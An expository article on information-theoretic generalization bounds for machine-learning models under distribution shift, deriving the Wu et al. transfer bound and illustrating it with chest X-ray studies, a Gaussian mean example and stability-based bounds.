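# Information-theoretic generalization bounds under distribution shift and transfer

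## Source, target and the gap a bound must cover

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Most such bounds assume that the new data follow the same probability distribution as the training data, which is often false. Since the mid-2000s, learning theorists have worked on bounds that don't need this assumption, in a field called transfer learning or domain adaptation. The information-theoretic bounds in this field contain a learning term, which measures how strongly the model depends on its particular training sample, and a shift term, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one.

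Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored 0.756 on a third set, from Indiana, but that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop could have been due to chance. Mount Sinai's patients were older than the NIH's (63 years on average, against 47), and far more of their images showed pneumonia (34.2%, against 1.2%).

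The size of the drop varies a lot. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance at outside sites in all six studies it covered. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, while another's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%.

### Loss, risk and the two gaps

Each example is a pair $Z=(X,Y)$, here an image $X$ and its label $Y$. The source distribution $P$ generates the training data (Mount Sinai), and the target distribution $Q$ generates the data the model is used on (the NIH). The training sample $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from $P$. A learning algorithm turns $S$ into a model $W$, which is random because $S$ is random and the algorithm may add randomness of its own.

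A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ gives the cost of model $w$'s answer on example $z$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Three averages follow from it:

$$\hat R_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i),\qquad R_P(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\,\ell(w,Z),\qquad R_Q(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\,\ell(w,Z).$$

We can compute the training loss $\hat R_S$ exactly, but not the source risk $R_P$ or the target risk $R_Q$. Under 0-1 loss, these two risks are the error rates at the source and target hospitals.

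AUC does not fit this scheme because it compares pairs of patients instead of averaging losses over single examples. Accuracy does fit, and *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new network component for medical images, reports it for both source and target. Its chest X-ray classifier was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and reached 97.9% accuracy within that group. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, with no retraining, accuracy was 79.5%. So $R_P$ is about 0.021 and $R_Q$ about 0.205. The classifier still ranked the outside patients well, with an AUC of 0.949, but it misclassified far too many healthy people as sick. A bound on the 0-1 loss concerns these errors, and a user who cares only about ranking would need a different loss.

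There are two gaps to keep apart. The source-to-target gap is $R_Q(W)-R_P(W)$, the change in risk when the same model moves from one distribution to the other. In the Guangzhou case it is about 0.184. The training-to-target gap is $R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)$, the distance from the number on the developer's screen to the error rate in use. Adding and subtracting $R_P(W)$ connects them:

$$\underbrace{R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)}_{\text{training-to-target}}=\underbrace{R_Q(W)-R_P(W)}_{\text{source-to-target}}+\underbrace{R_P(W)-\hat R_S(W)}_{\text{ordinary generalization gap}}.$$

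The last piece is overfitting, which involves no shift and is what classical theory deals with. More training data from Mount Sinai will usually reduce it but generally won't reduce the source-to-target gap, because the NIH data remain just as different. That gap can also be negative if the target patients happen to be easier cases.

### Measuring dependence, and the bound without shift

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities. For discrete $Z$,

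$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_z P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The KL divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the pneumonia labels alone in the hospital case, the divergence is 0.88 nats going from 34.2% to 1.2%, and 0.36 nats with the hospitals swapped. The order of the arguments therefore matters, and it matters most when the divergence is infinite, which happens whenever $P$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $Q$. If a hospital trains a model on children and adults but deploys it only on adults, $D(P\|Q)=\infty$, even though the training data included every kind of patient the model will be used on. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, reasonably treat this as a serious disadvantage of KL.

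Mutual information applies the same divergence to the model and its training sample:

$$I(W;S)=D\big(P_{W,S}\,\|\,P_W\otimes P_S\big).$$

Here $P_{W,S}$ is the true joint distribution of model and sample, and $P_W\otimes P_S$ is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. An algorithm that ignores its data has $I(W;S)=0$, and one that picks among $k$ models has $I(W;S)\le\ln k$. For some deterministic algorithms with continuous parameters, $I(W;S)$ is infinite.

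An older way to express the same concern is algorithmic stability: replacing one training example should change the learned model, or its loss, only a little. In the uniform version, which goes back to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff, a deterministic algorithm $A$ is $\beta$-stable if

$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|\le\beta$$

for every sample $S$, every test example $z$ and every $i$, where $S^{(i)}$ is $S$ with its $i$-th example replaced. This is a worst-case property of the algorithm. Mutual information depends on $P$ as well, so it can be small for an algorithm that misbehaves only on samples that $P$ hardly ever produces.

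One more condition keeps extreme losses in check. A random quantity $U$ is subgaussian with parameter $r$ if

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(U-\mathbb{E}U)}\le\frac{\lambda^2r^2}{2}\quad\text{for all real }\lambda,$$

which means roughly that large deviations are no likelier than for a normal distribution with standard deviation $r$. Any loss confined to an interval $[a,b]$ satisfies this with $r=(b-a)/2$, so the 0-1 loss has $r=1/2$. For bounded losses the condition holds under every distribution, $P$ and $Q$ alike. For unbounded ones, such as squared error, somebody has to check it, and under the particular distribution that the theorem names.

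With these pieces, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the bound from which the rest of the subject starts. If $\ell(w,Z)$ is subgaussian with parameter $r$ under $P$ for every $w$, then

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2r^2\,I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a developer fixes 1,000 candidate classifiers in advance and picks the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 images. Then $I(W;S)\le\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ and the right-hand side is about 0.019, so the chosen classifier's source error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most 1.9 percentage points on average. With 100 images, the limit is 19 points.

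The bound applies to the signed gap averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so a large gap on one sample can cancel an opposite gap on another. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute gap, which adds only $\ln 2$ to the mutual information term (giving 0.0195 instead of 0.0186 in the example). Using absolute values prevents the cancelling, but the result is still an average over samples.

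### Three kinds of shift

Nothing so far restricts how $Q$ may differ from $P$. Researchers usually classify shifts by factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels and identifying which factor differs between $P$ and $Q$.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given an input does not, so $P_X\ne Q_X$ but $P_{Y|X}=Q_{Y|X}$. For example, a hospital's images look different after it buys new scanners, but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes.

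Under label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not ($P_Y\ne Q_Y$ but $P_{X|Y}=Q_{X|Y}$). Medical writers call it prevalence shift. If a training hospital saw pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and a clinic sees it in 1.2%, this would be pure label shift if pneumonia images looked the same at both sites and healthy images did too.

Concept shift is a change in $P_{Y|X}$, the distribution of labels for a given input. For example, when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, an image that was labelled positive may now be labelled negative. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term "annotation shift" for changes in labelling policy or in the annotators' experience, and warns that correcting for it may require laborious relabelling.

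The three kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose an image has features that are ten times as common among pneumonia patients as among others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given that image is 84% when the prevalence is 34.2%, and 11% when it is 1.2%. Pure label shift therefore also changes the distribution of the label given the input, so the covariate shift assumption that this distribution stays fixed is false here.

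Real cases tend to mix all three kinds of shift. The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study differed in patient age, pneumonia prevalence and labelling method. The NIH's labels came from a rule-based program applied to its radiology reports, while Mount Sinai's came from a statistical model trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. "Pneumonia" may therefore not have meant quite the same thing in both sets of labels.

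The data from Zech and colleagues allow a rough check of whether only the prevalence changed. Under such pure label shift, the KL divergence between the two hospitals' images could not exceed the divergence between their labels, 0.88 nats. But they also trained a network to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Grouping the images by the network's prediction cannot increase the KL divergence, and the divergence after grouping is still about 7.5 nats. The images must therefore have differed within the classes as well.

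*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) cautions that a correction designed for label shift may badly degrade a model if the data actually has covariate shift.

For KL, the split into factors carries over to the divergence:

$$D(P\|Q)=D(P_X\|Q_X)+\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\,D\big(P_{Y|X}\|Q_{Y|X}\big).$$

The first part depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data provide information about it. The second part is zero under covariate shift, but confirming this requires target labels.

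### Where the bounds came from

The first influential bounds came from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), whose running example was a spam filter that learns from one set of users' email and then serves a new user. The paper bounds a classifier's target error by the sum of its source error, a divergence between the two input distributions, and the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. It assumes that both domains share one labelling rule. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) lets the rules differ. It does not use KL or similar measures because no one can estimate them accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Its divergence counts only differences that classifiers in the given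 class can detect, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate it.

These bounds hold with high probability for every classifier in the class at once, so they don't depend on how the algorithm chose the one in use. The information-theoretic bounds grew out of Daniel Russo and James Zou's work on bias in data analysis, which Xu and Raginsky extended to infinite sets of models. In *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to distribution shift by adding $D(P\|Q)$ to the learning term under the square root, and they noted that this addition does not vanish as $n$ grows. Within months, Jose and Simeone replaced the KL divergence with a related divergence that stays finite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) also uses a learning term and a divergence, for models that many devices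 train together while their data change. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) still takes the same-distribution bound as the standard result, which later work tightened by measuring information about one training example at a time.

Jose and Simeone consider the two families of bounds not directly comparable, because one holds with high probability for every model in a class and the other holds on average for the output of one algorithm.

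### What the user of a bound has to settle

The gap a bound must cover depends on whether the developer held out any source data. With 10,000 held-out source images, Hoeffding's inequality places $R_P$ within 1.4 percentage points of the error rate measured on them, at 95% confidence. The bound then needs no learning term and must cover only the source-to-target gap. If the developer trained on all the data, the bound must cover the whole training-to-target gap.

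A bound can cover either the training procedure or one trained model. A bound on the average over training samples describes the procedure, so the particular network a hospital runs could have a gap larger than the bound. A guarantee for one fixed model does not apply to the new $W$ that retraining produces.

The choice of $Q$ is easy to leave vague. The Guangzhou classifier's 20.5% error came from a test set in which, judging by the published rates, about half the images showed pneumonia. It correctly classified 99.4% of the images with pneumonia and 59.4% of the healthy ones. If those two rates held in a clinic with a prevalence of 1.2%, its error rate would be about 40%. A single product can also have more than one $Q$. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested one commercial model in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to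 0.92.

How the gap can be bounded depends mostly on what the user knows about $Q$. With labelled target examples, the user can estimate $R_Q$ directly, if only roughly. Unlabelled examples show how the inputs are distributed but not whether $P_{Y|X}$ and $Q_{Y|X}$ differ, and most of the domain adaptation bounds that *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates contain a term that nobody can estimate. Before deployment there may be no target data, and then the shift term has to come from an assumed maximum for the divergence, which must be justified on other grounds.

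## How the basic bound is derived

Suppose a developer has $n$ labelled examples from the source distribution and none from the target. Wu and colleagues bounded the average training-to-target gap for this case in their 2020 conference paper. The full proof is in Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, and a revised journal version is Wu, Manton and colleagues (2024), *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning*. Their theorem is

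$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\Big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2r^2\big(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)\big)}.$$

The learning term $I(W;Z_i)$ is the mutual information between the model and a single training example, and the shift term is the KL divergence from source to target. The loss is subgaussian with parameter $r$ when the model and a target example are independent, that is, under the product distribution $P_W\otimes Q$.

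### One comparison per training example

The gap is an average of $n$ differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_W\otimes Q}\,\ell(W,Z)-\mathbb{E}_{P_{W,Z_i}}\,\ell(W,Z_i)\Big).$$

The first expectation evaluates the model on a fresh target example, and the second evaluates it on one of its own training examples. Both use the same function $\ell$, so they differ only in the joint distribution of the model and the example. In the second, the example comes from $P$ instead of $Q$, and the model depends on it. The proof requires a bound on how much the mean of a function can change when the underlying distribution changes by a known KL divergence.

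### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan supplied one. For two distributions $A$ and $B$ on the same space,

$$D(A\|B)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_A f-\ln\mathbb{E}_B e^{f}\Big\},$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions for which $\mathbb{E}_B e^f$ is finite. The proof uses only the "at least" half of this, which takes one line. Reweight $B$ by the factor $e^f/\mathbb{E}_B e^f$ to get a new distribution $B_f$. Writing out the log-ratios gives

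$$D(A\|B)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_A f-\ln\mathbb{E}_B e^{f}\Big)=D(A\|B_f)\ge 0.$$

Equality holds when $B_f=A$, which means that $f$ is the log-ratio of $A$ to $B$, up to an additive constant. For any other $f$ the inequality is strict, and the Gaussian example below shows the size of the gap.

Now let $A$ be the joint distribution $P_{W,Z_i}$, let $B$ be $P_W\otimes Q$, and put $f=-t\,\ell$ for some $t>0$. Rearranging gives

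$$\mathbb{E}_B\ell-\mathbb{E}_A\ell\le\frac1t\Big[D\big(P_{W,Z_i}\|P_W\otimes Q\big)+\ln\mathbb{E}_B\,e^{-t(\ell-\mathbb{E}_B\ell)}\Big].$$

The left side is one of the $n$ differences. The right side is a divergence plus a term that is large if the loss under $B$ sometimes falls far below its mean. Because $f$ has a minus sign, the inequality limits how much the target loss can exceed the training loss. Choosing $f=+t\,\ell$ instead limits how much the training loss can exceed the target loss, and this second bound depends on how often the loss is unusually high.

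### Splitting the divergence and choosing $t$

The divergence compares a dependent pair containing a source example with an independent pair containing a target example. Its log-ratio is a sum of two parts:

$$\ln\frac{P_{W,Z_i}(w,z)}{P_W(w)\,Q(z)}=\ln\frac{P_{W,Z_i}(w,z)}{P_W(w)\,P(z)}+\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

Averaging both sides under $P_{W,Z_i}$ turns the first part into mutual information and the second into the shift:

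$$D\big(P_{W,Z_i}\|P_W\otimes Q\big)=I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q).$$

This step is an identity, so it doesn't loosen the bound. The divergence has $P$ first because the average is over training examples, which come from $P$. When $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite, so is the bound, which is partly why other measures of shift exist.

Let $D_i=I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)$. The subgaussian condition bounds the logarithm in the inequality by $t^2r^2/2$, so each difference is at most $D_i/t+tr^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2D_i}/r$, where it equals $\sqrt{2r^2D_i}$. Averaging over the $n$ examples gives the theorem, and repeating the argument with $-f$ justifies the absolute value. For losses that are not subgaussian, Wu and colleagues use any available upper bound $\psi$ on the logarithm and minimize $(D_i+\psi)/t$ over $t$.

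The subgaussian condition here applies to a random model and a random target example together, whereas Xu and Raginsky's applied to each fixed model $w$ under $P$. Subtracting $R_Q(w)$ from the loss inside $f$ allows a condition on each fixed $w$ under $Q$ instead, but source data alone would not establish either of these target conditions. The 0-1 loss always satisfies both with $r=1/2$, so each root becomes $\sqrt{(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q))/2}$.

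In that formula, a shift of 2 nats is enough to make the bound vacuous for an error rate, because the shift term alone reaches 1. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH differed by at least about 7.5 nats, which makes the term at least about 1.9. Even if only the prevalence of pneumonia had changed, the divergence of 0.88 nats between the label distributions would allow a gap of 66 percentage points.

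### Why the bound uses one example at a time

The learning term measures the information the model carries about each example, rather than $I(W;S)$, the information it carries about the whole sample. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) made this change for the case without shift, and Wu and colleagues adopted it. Algorithmic stability, which also concerns the effect of one example, inspired the change.

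Per-example information never gives a worse result. The chain rule splits $I(W;S)$ into the information that each example adds once the earlier ones are known. Because the examples are independent, each such piece is at least $I(W;Z_i)$, and so $\sum_i I(W;Z_i)\le I(W;S)$. The square root is concave, so an average of roots is at most the root of the average (Jensen's inequality). Together these give

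$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2r^2\big(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)\big)}\le\sqrt{2r^2\Big(\frac{I(W;S)}{n}+D(P\|Q)\Big)}.$$

The right-hand side is Wu and colleagues' looser version, which becomes Xu and Raginsky's bound when $P=Q$. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), a study of data augmentation, uses the same comparison for the case without shift.

Per-example information can be much smaller than $I(W;S)$. Suppose the examples are $n\ge2$ fair coin flips and the "model" records only whether the number of heads is odd. The model carries $\ln 2$ nats about the sample but nothing about any single flip. Without shift, the per-example bound is zero, and so is the true average gap, because each term in the gap involves the model and only one example. Per-example information can be finite even when $I(W;S)$ is infinite, as in the Gaussian example below. It is also easier to estimate, because the size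 of a single example does not grow with $n$.

The whole-sample version still shows why the shift term doesn't shrink with more data. Comparing the model and its full sample with an independent model and $n$ target examples gives a divergence of $I(W;S)+n\,D(P\|Q)$, since each training example adds $D(P\|Q)$. Averaging $n$ independent losses divides $r^2$ by $n$, which cancels the factor of $n$ in the shift term and leaves only the learning term divided by $n$.

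### One root against two

A more obvious route would bound the two pieces of the gap separately. The Donsker–Varadhan argument limits the source-to-target gap to $\sqrt{2r^2D(P\|Q)}$, Bu and colleagues' bound limits the ordinary generalization gap, and the sum covers both:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2r^2I(W;Z_i)}+\sqrt{2r^2D(P\|Q)}.$$

Taking separate roots is valid, but for the same $r$ it never gives a smaller bound than the single root, because $\sqrt{a+b}\le\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. The single root reduces the bound most, by 29%, when learning and shift contribute equally.

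Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who picks one of 1,000 classifiers using 10,000 images, also faces a shift of 0.01 nats. Bounded separately, the learning term is 1.9 percentage points and the shift term is 7.1, for a total of 8.9 (summed before rounding). Combining the two terms under one square root gives 7.3. The learning term then adds only about a quarter of a point to the shift term, so reducing overfitting further would hardly improve this bound.

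A bound with two separate square roots can be tighter than one with a single root when the loss varies much less under the source than under the target. The separate root for the learning term can use the smaller source value of $r$, whereas the single root uses the target value for everything under it. If the loss is bounded and $r=(b-a)/2$ is used for both distributions, the two-root bound is never tighter.

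### A worked example: estimating a mean

Wu and colleagues test their bound on an exactly solvable problem adapted from Bu and colleagues. The source distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance 1, and the target is normal with mean $m'$ and the same variance. The model is a single number $W$, the average of the $n$ training values, and the loss on a value $Z$ is the squared error $(W-Z)^2$. Let $n=100$ and the means differ by $\delta=0.5$.

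The average $W$ has variance 0.01 around $m$, so its expected squared distance from a new target value is $1+0.01+0.25=1.26$. Its expected loss on the training values is only 0.99, because $W$ is the number that fits them best. The true gap is therefore $1.26-0.99=0.27$, or in general $2/n+\delta^2$. Both the 2022 and 2024 versions print this result with the sign reversed, as training loss minus target risk.

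For the bound, the shift term is $\delta^2/2=0.125$ nats. The learning term is $I(W;Z_i)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{100}{99}\approx0.005$, although $I(W;S)$ is infinite here, so a bound based on the whole sample would be useless. That leaves $r$. Under $P_W\otimes Q$ the error $W-Z$ is normal with mean $\delta$ or $-\delta$, depending on which mean is larger, and variance $s^2=1.01$. For $t>0$,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t(\ell-\mathbb{E}\ell)}=ts^2-\tfrac12\ln(1+2ts^2)+\frac{2t^2s^2\delta^2}{1+2ts^2}\le t^2\big(s^4+2s^2\delta^2\big).$$

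Matching the right-hand side with $t^2r^2/2$ gives $r^2=2s^4+4s^2\delta^2\approx3.05$. This is the variance of the loss, and no smaller value would work for all $t$. The bound is then $\sqrt{2\times3.05\times0.130}\approx0.89$. Using two separate square roots would give 1.02, even with the smaller $r$ that applies to the source.

| Case | Learning term (nats) | Shift term (nats) | Bound | True gap |
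|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, means 0.5 apart | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 100 examples, no shift | 0.005 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited examples, means 0.5 apart | 0 | 0.125 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

More source data shrinks only the learning term. Going from 100 source examples to an unlimited number lowers the bound from 0.89 to 0.87 and the true gap from 0.27 to 0.25. Nearly all of the bound and the gap comes from the half-unit difference between the means, which more source data does not change. A developer would gain more here from learning about the target or adding target examples to the training set.

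The calculation covers only one tail of the loss. Squared normal errors can be very large, and $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t\ell}$ is infinite once $t$ reaches about 0.495, so this loss is not subgaussian in the full sense, although Wu and colleagues call it that. The upper bound on the gap still holds because it uses only $f=-t\,\ell$, and a squared error cannot be negative. Bu and colleagues make the same point for the case without shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states a more general theorem with a one-sided condition, as *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* does for the per-example bound without shift. The calculation does not bound the absolute value of the gap, because it gives no limit on how far the target risk could fall below the training loss.

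### Where the slack comes from

A bound of 0.89 on a gap of 0.27 is rather loose. Part of the excess comes from replacing the exact logarithm with $t^2r^2/2$. Minimizing with the exact expression brings the bound down to about 0.70, and that is the best this argument can do with the loss itself as $f$. (The 2020 conference paper prints a formula that would give 0.39 here. It does not follow from the theorem, and the later versions replace it.)

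The rest comes from the choice of $f$. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is exact only when $f$ is the log-ratio of the two distributions, and squared error is not close to that log-ratio. In their 2024 version, Wu and colleagues point out that the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss of the best target model on the same example, is a better choice. With unlimited data, the log-ratio in this problem is exactly minus one half of the excess loss.

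A central condition, which is an additional assumption about the lower tail of the excess loss, leads to a bound on the excess risk with no square root. The excess risk is the amount by which the model's target risk exceeds that of the best possible model. In the example with unlimited data, the bound is 0.5 and the true excess risk is 0.25. The bound is still twice the true value, but this ratio stays the same however small the shift is.

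The square-root bound is looser relative to the true gap when the shift is small. With unlimited data and means $\delta$ apart, the bound is $\sqrt{2\delta^2+4\delta^4}$ and the true gap is $\delta^2$. At $\delta=2$, the bound is about 8.5 and the gap is 4, so the bound is about twice the gap. At $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.14 and the gap is 0.01, so the bound is about 14 times the gap.

The square-root bound can be nearly tight. If a fixed classifier is wrong on 50% of source examples and 60% of target examples, and the two distributions differ only in that error rate, the divergence is 0.0204 nats. The bound is then 10.1 percentage points, and the true gap is 10. A theorem that covers every bounded loss can't do much better than this, so improvements require further assumptions about the problem.

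### An average over training runs

Like Xu and Raginsky's bound, the theorem bounds only an average over training samples and any randomness in the algorithm. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains this for the case without shift. Bu and colleagues note that "generalization error" usually means the gap for one particular model, while they use it for its mean.

In the Gaussian example, averaging hides how much the gap varies between training samples. With 100 examples and no shift, the average gap is 0.02 and the bound is 0.14, so the theorem holds. But the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across training samples, and it exceeds the bound in roughly one training run in five. With the half-unit shift, the standard deviation is 0.17, and the gap is very unlikely to exceed the bound of 0.89, but only because that bound is so loose.

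The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because its limit is added to the training loss averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, and the developer has seen the loss on only one. If that sample is easy to fit, its training loss plus the limit can be lower than the model's actual target risk. Markov's inequality converts a limit on the average into a weak statement about single runs. For example, if the average target error is at most 10%, then at most one run in five can produce a model with an error of 50% or more.

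## Bounding the learning term by information or stability

A developer can't measure the learning term in Wu and colleagues' theorem, $I(W;Z_i)$, on a finished model, because it depends on the unknown source distribution and on the models that other training samples would have produced. Counting the candidates was enough to bound the term for the developer who picked one of 1,000 classifiers, but continuous parameters allow infinitely many candidates. The usual alternatives are to show that no single example can change the model much (stability), or to add noise during training so that the model retains little information about its examples.

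### Replacing one example

Suppose the algorithm is $\beta$-stable, so that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most $\beta$. Let $Z'$ be a fresh source example, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training sample with $Z'$ in place of $Z_i$. Since $Z'$ and $Z_i$ have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average, and this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big]\le\beta.$$

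The swap works only if $Z'$ comes from $P$. To reach the target risk, the developer has to add the source-to-target gap separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le\beta+\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-R_P(W)\big].$$

Stability does not bound the discrepancy between source and target. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) proves a stability bound for target domains absent from training, and that bound also includes a separate term for this discrepancy.

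Regularization is the standard way to get a small $\beta$. Take a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$, inputs of length at most 1 and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $w$, meaning that moving $w$ by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. The developer minimizes the training loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. Call this objective $F_S$, and let $w$ and $w'$ be the minimizers for $S$ and for $S'=S^{(i)}$. The regularizer makes each objective rise by at least $\frac\lambda2\|w-w'\|^2$ between its own minimizer and the other one. Adding the two inequalities gives

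$$\lambda\|w-w'\|^2\le\big[F_S(w')-F_{S'}(w')\big]-\big[F_S(w)-F_{S'}(w)\big]\le\frac2n\|w-w'\|,$$

where the last step holds because the objectives differ in a single example, which has weight $1/n$. So $w$ moves by at most $2/(\lambda n)$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$ that is 0.002, and $\beta=0.002$ as well.

This calculation doesn't require knowing $P$, and it works for a deterministic algorithm even when $I(W;S)$ is infinite. It applies to the logistic loss rather than the error rate, but a wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least $\ln2$, so the target error rate is at most the target logistic loss divided by $\ln2$. Weaker regularization lets the model fit the data more closely but makes the algorithm less stable, with $\beta=0.2$ at $\lambda=0.001$.

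Deep networks are not convex, so this derivation fails for them. Computing $\beta$ directly would mean bounding the change in loss over every pair of neighbouring training samples and every test example. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore replaces the worst case with quantities that a developer can certify from the sample at hand.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that uniform stability limits the gap only on average over training samples. In the logistic example, the guarantee for a single sample is much weaker. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool for going from averages to single samples, guarantees with 95% confidence only that the gap is at most about 0.5 above its average. Sharper inequalities exist, but even for a fixed model, the average loss over 10,000 examples typically varies by more than 0.002 between samples.

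### The Wasserstein form

Liu and colleagues give a bound that measures both terms by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the loss is $L_Z$-Lipschitz in the example and $L_W$-Lipschitz in the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\le L_Z\,W_1(P,Q)+\frac{L_W}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Z_i}\,W_1\big(P_{W|Z_i},P_W\big).$$

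The learning term compares the distribution of models given one training example with the distribution of models overall. Liu and colleagues interpret it as algorithmic stability. To see why, suppose we train once with $Z_i=z$ and once with $Z_i$ drawn afresh, keeping the other examples and the random seed fixed. The first model has distribution $P_{W|Z_i=z}$ and the second has distribution $P_W$. Pairing the models this way gives a coupling of the two distributions, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the average distance between the paired models. In the logistic example, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.002, the same bound as before.

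The Wasserstein term can also be far smaller than $\beta$, as with the earlier "model" that records only whether the number of heads is odd. Turning over one coin always changes this model, so it is as unstable as a model can be. But the model is independent of any single flip, so the Wasserstein term is zero.

In the logistic example, regularization also limits the shift term. The objective at $w=0$ is $\ln2$, so the penalty at the minimizer is at most $\ln2$, and the minimizer's length is at most $\sqrt{2\ln2/0.1}\approx3.7$. This length bounds how fast the loss changes with the input, so $L_Z\le3.7$ when labels stay fixed. If the shift moves inputs by an average distance of 0.01 without changing any labels, the shift term is at most 0.037. The whole bound is then 0.039, almost all of it from the shift term.

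### Adding noise to gradient descent

For models that are not convex, Wu and colleagues analyse gradient descent with added noise:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\hat R_S(W_{t-1})+N_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $N_t$ adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of the $d$ parameters. The gradient must have length at most $K$, which a developer can enforce by clipping (shortening any example's gradient that is longer than $K$).

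Their lemma limits what one step can reveal about the training sample. Given $W_{t-1}$, the step consists of a gradient part of length at most $\eta K$ plus the noise. Among random vectors with a given average squared length, a normal one has the greatest entropy (the measure of uncertainty behind mutual information), so the step's entropy is at most $\frac d2\ln\big(2\pi e(s^2+\eta^2K^2/d)\big)$. For someone who also knows $S$, only the noise is random, with entropy $\frac d2\ln(2\pi e s^2)$. The difference is the most that the step can leak:

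$$I(W_t;S\mid W_{t-1})\le\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta^2K^2}{d\,s^2}\Big)\le\frac{\eta^2K^2}{2s^2}.$$

By the chain rule, the per-step limits on leaked information add up to a limit on $I(W;S)$. With $\eta=s=0.01$ and $K=1$, the per-step limit is at most 0.5 nats, and it is close to 0.5 when $d$ is large. The limit on $I(W;S)$ after 1,000 steps is then about 500 nats. With 50,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound without shift is $\sqrt{500/(2\cdot50{,}000)}\approx0.07$. A shift of 0.01 nats raises it to 0.10.

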